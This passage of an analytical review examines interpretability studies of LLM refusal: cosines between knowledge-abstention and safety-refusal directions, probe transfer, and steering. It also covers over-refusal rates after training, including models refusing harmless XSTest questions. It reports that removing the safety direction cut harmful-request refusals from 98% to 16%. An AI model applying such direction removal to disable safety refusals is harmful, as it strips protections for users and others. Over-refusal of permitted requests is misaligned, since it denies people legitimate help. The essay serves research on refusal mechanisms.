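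For each kind of refusal, they computed the difference-in-means direction between refused and answered requests, just before the response. The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Unlike the directions in Joad and colleagues' study, these two have separate control groups, so the similarity can't come from subtracting the same mean twice. The result also held in two newer models.

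Son and colleagues then measured how much of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two, and got 0.92 to 0.95. This sounds like further evidence of a large shared component, but it follows from the cosine. If u and v are directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the common direction is (u + v)/|u + v|, and the part of u along it is

(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2)

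With c between 0.70 and 0.79, this gives 0.92 to 0.95. Two perpendicular directions (c = 0) would already give 0.71, so the cosine c is the result to explain.

Some of the similarity may come from how the researchers built the requests. In the phone-number example, both refused requests name an individual and both answered ones name an institution. Subtraction therefore leaves the difference between individuals and institutions in both of the resulting directions. This probably happened in other groups too, because the researchers recommended public institutions in their instructions for writing both kinds of answered request.

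The knowledge requests also come from sensitive areas, such as personal data, malware and dangerous chemicals. A model might decline to look up a fictional character's phone number partly because looking up people's phone numbers raises privacy concerns. The researchers checked that the models refused, but a refusal alone doesn't show why the model refused.

The hidden states may also reflect the words the model is about to write. In the final layer, the common direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3 1.7B. Nearly all of that model's "don't know" responses opened with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff, and a probe that separated these responses from wrong answers was detecting the upcoming phrase. But the cosine in Son and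 colleagues' study peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, while Mishra and colleagues found that a model's harm score began to follow its decision only about halfway through. The upcoming apology therefore probably doesn't explain all of the similarity at the peak.

### Why probes transfer better in one direction

Son and colleagues also trained probes to separate refused requests from answered ones. Probes trained on safety requests classified 80% to 86% of knowledge requests correctly, but probes trained on knowledge requests managed only 58% to 63% on safety requests. Guessing would give 50%. The gap was similar in ordinary and further-trained models, and in a separate set of 125 groups based on XSTest.

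Their explanation, which they call "commit-then-specify", is that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers add the reason. On this account, safety refusals consist mostly of the shared mechanism, while knowledge refusals depend more on a separate signal.

A simpler explanation is that knowledge probes learned to detect invented names. Suppose one axis measures a general tendency to refuse and another measures how invented a name seems. Answered requests are at (0, 0), safety refusals at (1, 0) and knowledge refusals at (1, 1.1). The directions from answered requests to each type of refusal then have a cosine similarity of 0.67, close to the measured values.

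A probe that uses the difference in means and a threshold at the midpoint gives these scores:

| Training requests | Threshold | Score of the other kind of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 1 | Detects all knowledge refusals |
| Knowledge | 1.105 | 1 | Misses all safety refusals |

The knowledge probe still scores every safety refusal above every answered request, but its threshold is too high because invented names raised the scores in training. Its accuracy on safety requests is therefore 50%, even though the shared signal is fully present. Reporting AUC as well as accuracy would help show whether this happened in the real models.

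The order implied by "commit-then-specify" could also mislead. A model can't sensibly commit to a refusal before something in the request has triggered it, so early layers must already contain some information about the reason. The last few layers may add the wording of the explanation. In those layers, the contrast between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Steering also changed the explanations the models gave, as it did in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

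### Impossible questions that models rarely refuse

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using questions that break the rules of mathematics or programming. Examples include finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and running a text operation on a number, which causes an error. Models sometimes give ordinary-looking answers to these questions, such as 0 or "True".

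The researchers first tested whether the models could tell impossible questions from similar answerable ones. At a chosen layer, they found the 100 main directions along which answerable questions vary and removed them from every hidden state. They then calculated the difference between the means of the remaining states for impossible and answerable questions. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this *recognition direction* separated new questions of the two kinds with a mean AUC of 0.939. A comparison of hard and easy answerable questions gave only 0.61, so difficulty alone does not explain the signal. The signal was also present in base models, before any instruction training.

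The direction for recognising impossible questions was almost perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, which was computed from harmful and harmless requests. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.087, which is small but larger than for random directions. Du and Hu conclude that the models recognise impossible questions but don't use that information to abstain from answering.

The low cosine is weak evidence for this conclusion by itself. A good response to an impossible calculation explains that the result is undefined. This need not resemble a refusal to help with a crime, so there is no obvious reason for the two directions to align. A direction based on the models' behaviour is more relevant. To find it, the researchers compared impossible questions where the model pointed out the problem with those where it answered anyway. In their main analysis, this direction had a cosine similarity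 of 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Recognition therefore seems to be partly connected to the right behaviour, in a way that has little to do with refusing harm.

Steering experiments support the connection. In Mistral 7B, adding the recognition direction made the model treat answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions it had previously challenged. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more frequent than with a random direction. On programming questions, both adding and subtracting the direction also substantially changed the behaviour of two of the other three models. Results on maths were mixed, with no clear effect in Qwen3 14B. Language models helped label the responses, and some comparisons used only a few dozen responses.

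Steering almost never produced phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know". The recognition direction can make a model say that a question is invalid without making it more likely to refuse in general.

### Why the cosines differ so much

Son and colleagues kept only requests that every model refused, so both of their directions include whatever changes when a model is about to refuse. Du and Hu, by contrast, studied questions that models often recognise as impossible but hardly ever refuse. They checked a sample of 50 impossible questions for each model and subject and found no plain refusals. Their recognition direction therefore contains little of the signal that precedes a refusal.

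Removing the variation among answerable questions also lowered the cosine in Du and Hu's study. Without that step, the cosine averaged 0.240 and ranged from 0.057 to 0.781. In a simple example, the directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.2, but removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are perpendicular.

Whether the first coordinate should be removed depends on what it represents. Du and Hu attribute most of the overlap to topic, format and sentence structure, which would justify removing it. But answerable questions might also vary in how ready the model is to answer them, in which case removing the coordinate could discard part of a signal that both kinds of refusal share. Without the removal, the average is still only 0.240, far below 0.70, so the choice of questions probably matters more than the removal.

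*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. It also uses matched pairs, but its knowledge questions come from ordinary trivia instead of sensitive requests. For example, a question about who wrote a novel appears once with a real title and once with an invented one. The harm pairs keep the same sentence but replace a harmful task with an innocent one, such as planning meals. A third set pairs ambiguous questions with clearer versions.

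In Qwen3 4B, the knowledge and harm directions with the strongest effects had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, so matching the requests is not enough to produce a value like 0.70. Son and colleagues used sensitive topics and similar replacements for both kinds of refusal, which may account for much of the difference. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the models differ and Itai and colleagues took their two directions from different layers.

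Although the harm and abstention directions had low cosine similarity, steering along either one changed both refusal of harmful requests and abstention on knowledge questions. For example, Qwen3 didn't recognise a character's name in a question about a film before steering. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it invented an actress for the part.

A small overlap may be enough for this effect. The researchers used a push of length 16 along one direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.19, about 3 units of that push also lie along the other direction (16 × 0.19 = 3.04), if we ignore the difference in layers. They report noticeable effects at small strengths, and the weakest push they tested was 2.

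Steering along the harm direction changed responses to ambiguous questions, but steering along the ambiguity direction didn't affect refusals of harmful requests. Overlap between the two directions can't fully explain this difference, because each overlaps the other equally. The model refused every harmful request before steering, so those refusals may have been harder to shift.

### Removing one direction at a time

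If both kinds of refusal depend on the same direction, removing it should weaken both. In the 2026 workshop study *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Abstention on questions the model couldn't answer went from 82% to 88%, a statistically insignificant change.

This is good evidence that "I don't know" responses can survive without the main safety direction. It is weaker evidence about whether safety refusals can survive without the knowledge direction, because removing that direction had only a weak effect. The knowledge direction may track missing knowledge without controlling the response, or other parts of the model may compensate for its loss.

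The cosine similarity between a model's "knowledge direction" and its "safety direction" depends on which requests researchers use to compute each one. Aaliyan found an average similarity of 0.049, while Son and colleagues found 0.79 in Llama 3 8B, a closely related model. A gap this large is more likely to come from the requests than from the models.

Itai and colleagues found that subtracting the harm direction reduced abstention on knowledge questions in Qwen3. This doesn't necessarily contradict Aaliyan's result, because the two interventions are different. Removing a direction sets a hidden state's component along it to zero, which changes almost nothing if a trivia question has almost no component along the harm direction. Subtracting a fixed amount pushes the component from about 0 to −16, which can affect the response even if the model normally makes no use of that direction for trivia.

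A low cosine also doesn't guarantee that two directions work independently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several independent directions that control refusal, and showed that perpendicular directions can affect each other when researchers intervene on them. Later layers combine their inputs in complicated ways, so changing one direction can alter how the model processes another.

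Joad and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that the internal signals for different kinds of refusal are partly shared and partly separate. After they removed the safety direction, models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories, such as incomplete requests or ones beyond the model's abilities. But when they removed a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, the models stopped refusing 70% to 87% of the requests they had refused before. Most directions computed from a single kind had much smaller effects in that test. The mixed direction probably captures more of what the different kinds of refusal have in common.

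### What training one kind of refusal does to the other

Son and colleagues also tested their models after each type of training. These tests give more direct evidence about refusal training than the geometry does. Each cell below lists the refusal rates on AdvBench's harmful requests, XSTest's harmless questions and TriviaQA's factual questions, in that order.

| Further training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
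|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% / 26.4% / 17.2% | 12.3% / 35.3% / 24.5% | 57.1% / 82.8% / 12.2% |
| Knowledge | 31.4% / 59.6% / 39.7% | 24.4% / 54.8% / 45.2% | 70.0% / 68.6% / 37.5% |
| Safety | 64.8% / 12.4% / 32.3% | 54.8% / 20.4% / 40.0% | 70.2% / 79.6% / 41.9% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 95.4% / 74.8% / 49.5% | 94.8% / 65.8% / 43.6% | 91.5% / 84.2% / 44.9% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 69.4% / 15.2% / 30.5% | 64.4% / 18.2% / 43.6% | 72.7% / 32.4% / 23.7% |

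Safety training and training to admit ignorance each affected the other kind of refusal. Training Llama to admit ignorance more than doubled its refusals of harmless questions that sound harmful, and safety training nearly doubled its refusals of trivia questions. When training to admit ignorance came after safety training, all three models refused over 90% of harmful requests, but Llama and Qwen also refused most of the harmless XSTest questions. Gemma is a partial exception, because training it only to admit ignorance reduced its over-refusal.

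The absolute figures may be unreliable. The original Llama model reportedly refused only 21.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but all of those in XSTest. Although the two tests differ, a gap this large suggests a problem with the scoring or the setup.

The spillover could come from a shared signal or from broader damage to the models. After safety training followed by knowledge training, Llama's accuracy on school maths fell from 65.5% to 35.3%, and its score on the MMLU exam from 62.9% to 46.6%. When knowledge training came first, both scores barely changed, at 66.6% for maths and 61.8% for MMLU. Refusals of trivia still rose from 17.2% to 30.5%, so general damage can't easily explain all of the change.
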